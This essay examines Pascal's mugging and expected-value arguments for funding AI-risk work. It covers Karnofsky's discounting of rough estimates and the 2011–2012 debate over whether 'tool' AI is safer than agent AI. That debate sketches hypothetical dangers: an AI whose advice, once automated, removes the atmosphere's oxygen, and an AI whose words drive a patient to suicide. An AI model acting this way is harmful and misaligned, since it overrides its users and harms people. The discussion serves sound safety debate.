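Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the alternatives in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

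There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept every trade and end up with the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The second is to refuse at some point, which they call timidity. A timid person turns down a much better prize because the chance of winning falls by a thousandth, and would still do so however much the devil raised the prize. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is worse than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

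People who put a ceiling on utility end up timid, because more years eventually add almost nothing. A probability threshold has the same effect more abruptly, since the ticket becomes worthless at the step where its probability falls below the threshold.

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option. Besides timidity, he objects that rejecting fanaticism can make strange things matter. On some non-fanatical theories, whether to take a gamble can depend on how much good there is in distant places and times that the gamble can't affect, so a donor might have to study the happiness of ancient civilisations before choosing a charity.

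A person can still refuse to pay a mugger if they judge timidity less implausible than the alternatives. But calling an argument fanatical isn't enough on its own to refute it. The paradox also doesn't establish where a timid person should stop trading. The chance of winning falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 9,200 trades and to 1 in a million after about 13,800, so someone could accept gambles at those odds and still refuse most of the devil's 50,000 trades.

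### A mugging without magic

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) retells Pascal's mugging without the magic and uses Bostrom's own estimate of the future. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says the only laboratory close to a vaccine belongs to a brewery that needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so humanity will survive if the descendant buys the stranger a pint.

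Pascal puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion and, if it is, the chance that the story about the brewery is true at one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway. That cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the dialogue has 200 by mistake), which is still a lot for a pint, so he buys it.

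The stranger then warns Pascal that tiny chances of enormous outcomes will keep driving his decisions even when nobody is mugging him. He will have to consider extinction even when buying groceries, because every action has some minute chance of saving or dooming humanity. One route to the shops might lead to a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war, and a shop with soothing blue packaging might calm some future statesman. The chances of saving and dooming humanity are no more likely to balance exactly here than they were with Yudkowsky's mugger.

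Monton's threshold for ignoring small probabilities is one in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's chance of one in a quadrillion is only twice that, but it is still too high for him to ignore. If he counts the 99% chance of later extinction as part of the gamble, his chance of securing the whole future falls to one in 100 quadrillion, which is low enough to ignore.

A better answer is that the money would do more good elsewhere. If a billion-dollar programme cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, then $2 cuts it by 2 in 10 trillion, which is 200 times the effect Pascal expects from the pint. A consistent maximiser would donate the $2 to the programme instead of buying the stranger a pint. He would still hardly lead an ordinary life, since the same reasoning applies to every other $2 he could spend.

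### Matthews and his critics

In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews described for Vox a conference he had attended that summer with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. People there kept telling him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes his answer that one could use this logic to defend just about anything.

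Matthews supposed that giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the gift would save an expected 10³⁵ lives. But it might cut the chance by only about 10⁻⁶⁶, in which case it would save less than a trillionth of an expected life. He didn't believe anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which estimate was right.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nothing is ever as unlikely as 10⁻⁶⁶, Matthews's figure for the chance of a donation doing any good. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI who, in the final second, is hit by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bombing. The researcher then learns that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied the odds of these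 events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times as likely as Matthews's figure.

This shows that Matthews picked a silly number, but his point still holds with more sensible ones. With Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives instead of 10⁵², and Matthews's optimistic figure of 10⁻¹⁷, a $1,000 donation would save a tenth of a life. That is $10,000 a life, about twice what GiveWell has usually estimated for its best malaria charities. If the donation were ten thousand times as effective, it would cost $1 a life. Both possibilities are well within the range that Alexander would allow, and we need evidence about what the donation does to tell them apart.

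Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, objected for a different reason. Matthews had given reasons to be unsure whether AI was dangerous, and Carey thought that someone who is unsure should guess a probability nearer 50% than 10⁻⁵⁰. That is a fair reply about the danger, but it doesn't apply to the effect of a donation. Someone who is unsure what $1,000 will achieve shouldn't guess that it has an even chance of saving the world. A reader who had been at the conference made roughly this point in Matthews's defence.

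Carey and Alexander both said that the leading figures in AI risk didn't rely on tiny probabilities. Their supporters often relied on them, though. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met argued mainly that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. The reader at the conference had heard similar reasoning there. Bostrom's calculations about reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point probably encouraged this reasoning.

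Yudkowsky had long objected to this way of arguing. In 2009 he complained that people inferred a low probability from high stakes, when the flaw in Pascal's original wager was the low probability. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013), he rejected any argument about existential risk that multiplies tiny probabilities by large impacts. He expected AI and several other technologies to shape humanity's future, so he thought anyone looking for a way to influence it should be able to find one with a reasonable chance of mattering. If a project had only a tiny chance, he thought there should be a better one to focus on.

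### The chance that one person makes a difference

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't show that any particular donation is a sensible bet. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). Suppose that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand it over, because the chance that he can affect the toss is tiny. Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference through AI safety work isn't tiny, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

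Yudkowsky applied his disclaimer to whole projects, so it doesn't rule out small individual contributions. If a large effort has a serious chance of success, each dollar given to it will inevitably add only a tiny part of that chance, and he saw nothing Pascalian in giving the dollar. He would object only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability.

In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin compares the small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe to political campaigning. He puts the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether the candidates differ enough to make volunteering worthwhile, but he says he has never heard anyone dismiss it just because it has a low probability of a high payoff. Lewis adds that a pilot who skips a briefing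 on engine failure will almost certainly land safely, yet passengers want pilots to attend. He suggests that nobody should raise the Pascal's mugging objection when the probability is above 1 in a million.

The table puts these cases in order, using two rates from earlier sections: Salamon's 2009 estimate that a dollar cut the risk by about one part in a billion, and the rate for the billion-dollar programme.

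| Action | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| Giving Bostrom's mugger a wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Buying Balfour's stranger a pint | 1 in 1 quadrillion |
| Giving $1,000 to the billion-dollar programme | 1 in 10 billion |
| Volunteering in a presidential campaign (Wiblin) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Giving the Singularity Institute $1,000, at Salamon's rate | 1 in 1 million |
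| Funding the whole billion-dollar programme | 1 in 10,000 |

The whole programme passes Lewis's test easily, but a $1,000 share of it fails by a factor of 10,000. Lewis anticipates this and would accept a small share if the larger effort it belongs to has a reasonable chance of success. That seems right for the programme, since otherwise a million donors could each have good reason not to fund something they ought to fund together. But a donor still has to know that the larger effort works, because Balfour's stranger could also claim to be collecting for a large campaign against the plague.

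Voting differs from AI safety work because past elections and opinion polls give some basis for estimating the odds that a vote will matter, and voters generally know which side their vote helps. A reader replying to Lewis proposed that probabilities are suspect only when they are both tiny and more or less made up. By that standard, a one-in-a-trillion chance of deflecting an asteroid would be acceptable if astronomers had calculated it properly, but nobody has calculated the effect of a year's work on AI safety that way. Another reader pointed out that such work could backfire, for instance by helping people build more powerful AI, so its value depends on the chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one. Karnofsky argued that rough estimates like these need heavy discounting before anyone acts on them.

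### Thorstad on "nontrivial" probabilities

David Thorstad thinks defenders of existential-risk work often answer objections by assigning probabilities. When a critic argues that a claim they depend on is unsupported, they reply that it must have at least a nontrivial probability, perhaps 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are this high. He calls this the nontrivial probability gambit and objects that it adds no evidence. In his view, a strong and initially implausible claim should get 1% only if someone has argued for it, and there are far too many imaginable futures to give each one 1% automatically.

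The most disputed claim is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. If it is false, humanity would probably succumb to some later disaster, and preventing this one would save far fewer than 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad had argued that the hypothesis was probably false. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered that "probably false" isn't enough to defeat the argument. If the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, the billion-dollar programme still saves 10¹² × 0.01 = 10¹⁰ future lives in expectation, at ten cents each. Chappell added that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and wasn't trying to persuade people who thought the true figure negligible.

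His arithmetic is right, and it shows that the dispute matters only if the two sides' estimates are far apart. The programme saves 800,000 living people in expectation. Future people outnumber them in the calculation unless the probability of the time of perils is below about 1 in a million.

The best reply to Thorstad is that there are reasons to believe in the time of perils, unlike the arbitrary stories a mugger makes up. In the argument over his charge, people compared the time of perils with a facetious "time of carols", in which someone ties up the whole population and makes them listen to Christmas carols. One participant answered that risk could fall in many ways, whereas the carols need a very particular chain of events. People also don't want to die in disasters and will probably keep trying to prevent them for as long as there are people, while nobody has a comparable motive to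 bring about the carols. These are the kind of reasons Thorstad asked for, and they make odds of a million to one against the time of perils look overconfident, though they don't establish 1% or any other particular figure.

His complaint is stronger when an argument needs several such claims to be true at once. Suppose the 10¹⁶ lives depend on four independent hypotheses about the distant future, and a defender gives each a 1% probability. The chance that all four are true is one in 100 million. In expectation, the programme then saves 10,000 future lives, at $100,000 each, and 800,000 people who are already alive, who account for nearly all of its value.

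## Can a rough estimate of a huge payoff be taken at face value?

Many of the estimates donors have seen of the payoff from AI-risk work are guesses multiplied by other guesses. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (August 2011), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization, argued that nobody should act on such an estimate, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

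Karnofsky still wanted donors to maximise expected value, but he objected to a method he called "explicit expected value", in which someone multiplies several rough figures and ranks charities by the result without asking how reliable it is. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you wildly guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The method implies that you should let the child drown. It would also give charities a reason to hide their results, since the details could only weaken an impressive estimate.

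### From restaurant reviews to a formula

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one seems the better bet, although its score is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. Doing the same for the restaurants gives:

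- New restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97
- Older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten instead of one or 100. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher number, and that little-known beers overtook mainstream ones when it lowered the number.

Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a version that uses margins of error. Assume that the values of the actions open to you follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Someone gives you an estimate *e*, whose error also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation *t*. Bayes' rule then gives:

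adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If *m* is 0 and *s* is 1, it simplifies to *e*/(1 + *t*²). An estimate of 10 then shrinks as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
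| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Now suppose that the estimate is *X* and so rough that the true figure could easily be zero or 2*X*. Setting the error equal to *X* gives an adjusted value of *X*/(*X*² + 1). This value falls as *X* rises above 1, from 0.5 when *X* is 1 to about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and about 0.001 when *X* is 1,000.

Karnofsky proposed this discount as a way to escape Pascal's mugging, because it grows faster than the claimed payoff. Assuming a 99.99% chance that an estimated payoff of *X* is worthless would not be enough, since the remaining expected value, 0.0001*X*, still grows without limit as *X* does.

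It does so only because the error grows with the estimate. If the error stayed at 10, an estimate of *X* would be worth *X*/101, so a large enough estimate would still outweigh the alternatives. But the error naturally grows when someone multiplies guesses together, because the same mistake about the chance of success becomes a bigger mistake about lives saved when more lives are at stake.

### Does the bell curve do all the work?

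In the comments on the GiveWell post, Yudkowsky objected to adjusting an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 down to 5. Both the prior and the estimate make 5 very unlikely, so he thought one should conclude that some assumption is wrong instead of settling on a value halfway between them. On Karnofsky's assumptions, an estimate that high would occur less than once in a trillion tries. The objection is weaker when the error is 10, because an estimate of 10 or more would then occur by chance about one time in six.

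Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, criticized the bell-curve prior. It gives a charity a chance of one in tens of thousands of being more than four standard deviations better than the median, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven better. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical efforts in rich ones. Shulman added that anyone who trusted such a prior would have to conclude that humanity has little chance of a long future. If humanity had a good chance, some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, would be immensely valuable, which the prior rules out.

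Karnofsky answered that every model simplifies, and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He had used bell curves for illustration, and said the same reasoning could apply to the logarithms of the values. That makes outstanding charities far less improbable, but it also makes the penalty for large claims much milder. If the logarithms follow the curves used above, and the error again matches the estimate, a claim of about 7 times the median value shrinks to 2.2 times the median, while a claim of 22,000 times shrinks to 1.8 times.

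He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. To see why, suppose a programme is either ordinary, with a value of 1, or exactly as good as its backers claim. The backers offer evidence that is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The table gives the programme's expected value under three priors, with the prior chance that the claim is true in brackets.

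| Prior | Claimed value of 1,000 | Claimed value of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance falls faster than the claim rises | 1.3 (1 in 32,000) | 1.01 (1 in 1 billion) |
| Chance falls exactly as fast | 11 (1 in 1,000) | 11 (1 in 1 million) |
| Chance falls more slowly | 93 (1 in 100) | 1,000 (1 in 10,000) |

The evidence is equally good throughout, but the larger claim is worth less under the steepest prior and far more under the shallowest. Karnofsky considered shallow priors unreasonable because they lead back to Pascal's mugging. His opponents could reply that a ceiling on utility, for example, would solve that problem without distorting beliefs about how good a programme might be.

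### The reply on LessWrong

A long essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2013, and funded by MIRI, argued that this kind of adjustment doesn't defeat the case for existential-risk charities. It warned donors against applying the same prior twice. If the person who made an estimate has already marked it down for seeming too good to be true, a donor who marks it down again will be too pessimistic.

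The essay mainly argued that only an extreme prior could shrink the estimates enough to matter. It compared Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar with that of aid charities, which could save a life for about $1,000. The aid charities would be the better choice only if Salamon's figure had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, even if we count only people alive today.

The essay also gave a much less speculative example, the search for dangerous asteroids. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a probability of one in a million per century. Astronomers had spent roughly $100 million on searches that ruled out an imminent impact of that size. If such an impact would kill everyone, and people could prevent any they saw coming, the searches cost about $10,000 for each living person saved in expectation. That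 is ten times the essay's figure for aid, but the searches would still be the better use of money if the future of humanity matters more than ten times as much as everyone now alive.

Karnofsky had defended his scepticism partly from experience, because rough calculations had often predicted enormous value and few of those predictions had come true. The essay answered that a few failures are only moderate evidence against projects whose own estimated chance of success was perhaps 10%. It added that the million or so American charities provide little evidence, since hardly any of them are trying to do the most good per dollar. People also often become confident of things that were initially very unlikely. The chance that a particular passer-by in a foreign city is someone you know may be one in billions, but if you do meet someone you know there, you are soon sure who it is.

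I think this last comparison is too hopeful. Seeing a familiar face gives you a lot of evidence at once, and you can check whether you're right by saying hello. Nobody can get comparable evidence about how a grant for AI safety will affect the world in thirty years.

Karnofsky replied that he thought the adjustment ruled out a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument for its own effectiveness, but he had never thought it ruled out existential-risk charities in general. He also said that his prior described how much better one action is than the alternatives, and did not make any particular event nearly impossible. A donor can overestimate how much better an action is by underestimating the alternatives. For example, someone whose life is saved may go on to help others, with some small chance of an enormous long-run effect.

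The essay included a rough guess at the size of one such effect. Saving a life in a poor country might bring the settlement of space forward by about 25 milliseconds, which is worth very little compared with even a tiny cut in extinction risk. The essay also acknowledged that economic growth might make humanity safer or put it in more danger. These effects could matter much more than 25 milliseconds of progress, but nobody in the exchange had a good estimate of them.

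### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are unbiased, picking the highest one can mislead a donor. Suppose your donation would save 10 lives at any of 100 well-studied programmes, and each programme's estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 lives. Another 100 programmes are just as good but more speculative, so their estimates have a standard error of 5. The highest of these will be about 22.5. A donor who chooses the highest estimate overall will nearly always choose a speculative programme, expect to save more than 20 lives, and actually save 10.

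Smith and Winkler described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006 and recommended a Bayesian adjustment much like Karnofsky's. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former analyst who led work on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, argues that this adjustment is rarely possible. To choose a sound prior, a donor would need records of many past estimates and of what the programmes achieved. Nobody has such records for most charities, let alone for efforts to prevent something that has never happened.

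The analyst borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. His example was estimating the chance that anyone will copy a human brain into a computer within his lifetime. He might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. If he treated that number like the odds of a coin toss, he would have false confidence in whatever he calculated from it.

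Karnofsky conceded that he couldn't write down his prior for charities. He preferred to rely on his intuition and say so openly, because a formula would leave out too much of what he knew. Coverage Critic objects that this is ordinary good judgement, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. That seems fair, but it doesn't justify taking the original estimates literally, because being unable to work out the right discount gives us no reason to think it is zero.

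Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, examines what happens if the donor allows for his own mistakes. He continues Bostrom's dialogue by giving Pascal a friend, Arnauld, who warns that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of mugger. One has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal can't tell them apart. Whichever kind he thinks he has met, the chance that the mugger is honest is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

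If Pascal thinks a mugger is the more honest kind, he should therefore halve his estimate. He would turn down an offer that seems worth 1.5 times his wallet, but still accept one that seems worth 100 times his wallet. If he thinks the mugger is the less honest kind, he should multiply his estimate by about 5,000, so he ends up giving his wallet to the muggers who look least trustworthy.

Russell also gives a reason to expect estimates of tiny probabilities to be too high. Someone who is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low will guess too high on average. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, guesses of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. But allowing for such errors only changes how much a mugger has to offer, and some offer is always large enough.

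Karnofsky gets a stronger result than Russell because he applies the prior to the value of the action, so a bigger promise is less believable. In Russell's examples, the prior applies to the mugger's honesty and stays the same however much the mugger promises. Pascal can justify refusing the mugger only if he already doubts that any action of his could do so much good.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

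In 2014 Karnofsky described two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person follows one chain of reasoning and acts on its conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers the question from many angles and weights each by its reliability, so no single argument can dominate just by producing an enormous number.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) gave a more formal version. He compared a 50% chance of winning $100 on a fair coin with a 50% chance of making $100 from a business you know little about. Each has an expected value of $50. If you have a poor record as an investor, that record is a second way of estimating what you will gain, and the earlier formula can combine it with the first.

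Suppose, for illustration, your record suggests your bets lose $10 on average, with a standard error of $20. If the error in the coin estimate is $1, the combined estimate is a gain of almost $50. If the error in the business estimate is $100, the combined estimate is a loss of about $8. These estimates favor taking the coin toss and turning down the business.

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to a charity that claims its work could save 10⁵⁰ lives. An unsure donor may think it overconfident to put the chance of success below one in a million, but even that chance implies 10⁴⁴ lives saved in expectation. Karnofsky objected that this turns confusion about a probability into near-certainty that the charity is the best in the world. If the donor is so unsure that the expected number of lives saved could be almost anything from zero to 10⁴⁹, the estimate should barely change what the donor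 already believed about giving to charity.

Karnofsky claimed that this doesn't depend on bell curves, and worked through an example with priors that allow for extreme values. He later added a note that he had used medians instead of means because the means came out unrealistically high. This is a serious gap, since an expected value is a mean, and the dispute is about whether rare, enormous successes should dominate it. He said the same points held for means, but that nobody had done the work to build a suitable example.

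The formula also assumes that the errors in different perspectives are unrelated. Someone might doubt the danger from AI because it sounds like science fiction, because most experts aren't worried, and because no respectable charity works on it. But if the experts and charities were also put off by how it sounds, these are hardly three separate reasons.

Cluster thinking doesn't always lead to the conventional choice. One rule of thumb Karnofsky trusted was that people should take precautions against the worst threats they can think of. He thought this rule supported work on global catastrophic risks even without a precise estimate of its value.

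### How large a discount would change the decision?

We can compare the earlier estimates for AI risk with a malaria charity that saves a life for about $5,000. The last column shows how many times too optimistic each estimate would have to be for the malaria charity to be the better choice.

| Estimate | Cost per life | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Billion-dollar programme, living people only | $1,250 | 4 |
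| Salamon's 2009 estimate, living people only | $0.125 | 40,000 |
| Billion-dollar programme, 10¹⁶ future lives | $0.001 | 5 million |

Karnofsky's argument easily justifies discounting the estimate by a factor of 4 for a programme whose effect nobody has measured. A donor who cares only about people alive today therefore needs good evidence that the programme works before preferring it to malaria nets. The argument justifies a discount by a factor of 5 million only if the prior makes such valuable opportunities extremely rare, and Karnofsky and his critics couldn't agree on which prior to use.

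How plausible such an estimate looks depends largely on what we compare the programme with. A claim to be thousands of times better than malaria nets looks absurd among charitable donations in general, but less so among early efforts to deal with a large and neglected danger. That second group, however, would also include many precautions against disasters that never came. GiveWell acknowledged the difficulty of choosing a comparison group even for deworming, where a donor could base a starting estimate on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind.

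None of this shows that the danger from AI is small. Yudkowsky wrote in 2011 that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend at least $10 million a year on making superhuman AI friendly. Karnofsky thought donors should get to know the people and the issues well enough to reduce their uncertainty about whether a particular donation would help. He thought this could justify supporting even a project with a very small chance of success. MIRI asked him to add that it considered the risk it was working on highly probable.

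## Why did Holden Karnofsky reject the Singularity Institute's case and later fund work on AI risk?

Karnofsky advised donors against the Singularity Institute in 2012 mainly because he thought it had the wrong picture of advanced AI and doubted its staff could do the job. He never claimed that his discount on rough estimates ruled out all work on AI risk. By 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran, was funding research on it. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons to ignore the danger, and he changed his mind largely because he found that most of them hadn't thought about it.

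Karnofsky first heard the institute's case in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He found it fascinating and accepted that a very powerful AI needn't share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and he took this as a sign that strong counterarguments existed, even if he didn't know what they were. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he calls this lack of endorsement the most important evidence he had at the time. In 2011 he began studying the subject more seriously and came to think that the missing counterargument rested on the difference between a tool and an agent.

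### "Google Maps AGI"

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone with Dario Amodei and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) then argued by email for six weeks and agreed to publish the exchange.

Karnofsky thought it might be too early to develop tools for making AGI safe, and compared the attempt to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his position to having a terminal disease, where looking for a cure too early is much better than doing nothing. Amodei also worried that nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like, and that the steps that seemed likely to prevent a disaster might cause one.

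Karnofsky expected specialised AI systems to make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built AGI. An AI that could only do philosophy, for example, might quickly reproduce everything the institute had worked out and go far beyond it. If AGI did arrive suddenly, he expected it to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the results of various actions, rank them and display the best one without carrying it out.

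Tallinn pointed out that somebody could easily add a short program that kept asking the AI for the best action and performed it. The program might, for instance, keep asking which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, and that even without such a program the AI would be enormously dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted power. But he thought a power-hungry user would ignore any research on making AI Friendly, and a reasonable one wouldn't be tempted to let the AI act by itself.

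They also disagreed about how people would build AGI. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions to help write later ones. Karnofsky thought they would need to understand intelligence first. He cited chess, where the best programs of the day relied on methods that humans had written, rather than learning the game from its rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from its rules alone in 2017. Karnofsky had allowed for this, because a computer can simulate everything that matters in chess, but he doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, since that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world.

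Near the end, Tallinn tried to reduce Karnofsky's view to the claim that there was at least a 99% chance that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no dangerous side effects, and would not be used to create another kind of AGI. Each condition would have to be about 99.7% likely, given the ones before it. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10% because so many things had to go right, and probably less than 1% once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes.

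Karnofsky didn't need to be nearly so confident to prefer another charity. An 80% chance that the institute's research would prove irrelevant would alone cut the value of a donation to a fifth, which could easily change a donor's choice. Only a donor who thinks the stakes dwarf everything else would have to be shown that the research is almost certainly useless before giving elsewhere. Karnofsky noted this disagreement about where the burden of proof lay.

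### The objections of May 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong and promised to consider up to 50,000 words of official reply. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had read a draft before it was published. He told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the institute had never clearly answered the rest in writing.

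Karnofsky thought that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its Friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have translated their values into mathematics wrongly, or the values themselves might have terrible consequences. The AI might also have a mistaken model of the world, and nobody might notice until it had changed its surroundings. Complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them, and the institute itself held that one small error could be fatal.

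Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard to build and added more ways the effort could fail. He suggested that perhaps no team of humans was clever enough to build it, or unselfish enough to choose it over an AI that would make them rulers of the universe. But he thought that if nobody tried, the result would almost certainly be an unfriendly AI.

That partly answers the objection. Suppose disaster is 99% likely if someone builds a superintelligent agent without the institute's research, and 90% likely with it. If someone does build one, the research cuts the risk by nine percentage points, 900 times as much as the billion-dollar programme described earlier. Karnofsky's pessimism therefore counts against the research only if people can avoid building such an agent.

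**The institute had neglected tools.** Karnofsky thought people could avoid the danger of AGI agents by building tools instead. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but the tool explains its results to a person, while the agent carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the two steps can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected the same of AGI. A tool with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study Friendliness before they built any agents. He thought the institute might be increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

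Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that calculating the best plan was much harder than Karnofsky suggested. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and an AGI couldn't check every possible plan, so its answer would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. It would also have to do original research and write its own code to outdo humans at hard problems. For example, it took 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube.

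People might not be able to check the answer, either. The full explanation for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of possible positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, doctors may have to use it without being able to verify it.

Programming the AI to make people understand its predictions creates another problem. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. An AI that chooses its words for their effect on the listener is acting on the world, even if it can only talk. Karnofsky's design would avoid this if the program displayed its results by fixed rules, as Google Maps does, but such a simple display might not be enough to explain a plan that no human could have thought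 of.

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally gives advice instead of acting. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone, because waiting for a person would take too long. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful than tools, so even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world.

Both men argued that the institute was trying to recruit the specialists who could judge which design was safer. Yudkowsky thought it unfair to call the institute negligent for not discussing tools, since other respected thinkers each had their own "obvious" solution and hardly any had chosen tools. He granted that tools might be the right solution, and that an AI that didn't modify itself would remove part of the problem. He also admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what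 people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestions.

**Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario needed too many things to be true.** He thought Friendliness research depended on a sudden jump to AGI. Without one, better tools might transform the world first and leave the research out of date. The research also assumed that an AI's intelligence was separate from its goals. But programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's Siri by how helpful it was, so making an AI intelligent might already involve making it do what people wanted. Karnofsky saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

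Muehlhauser replied that the case rested on much less: that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they wouldn't necessarily do what people wanted, and that work done now could improve the odds. None of this required a sudden jump. He added that the institute's specialists would study which kinds of research were likely to remain useful.

This makes the danger more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone in 2012 knew how to reduce it, which was the doubt Karnofsky had raised with Tallinn. It is also easy to make an opponent's view look improbable by listing everything it assumes, as Tallinn had done with Karnofsky's view a year earlier.

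### Doubts about the organisation

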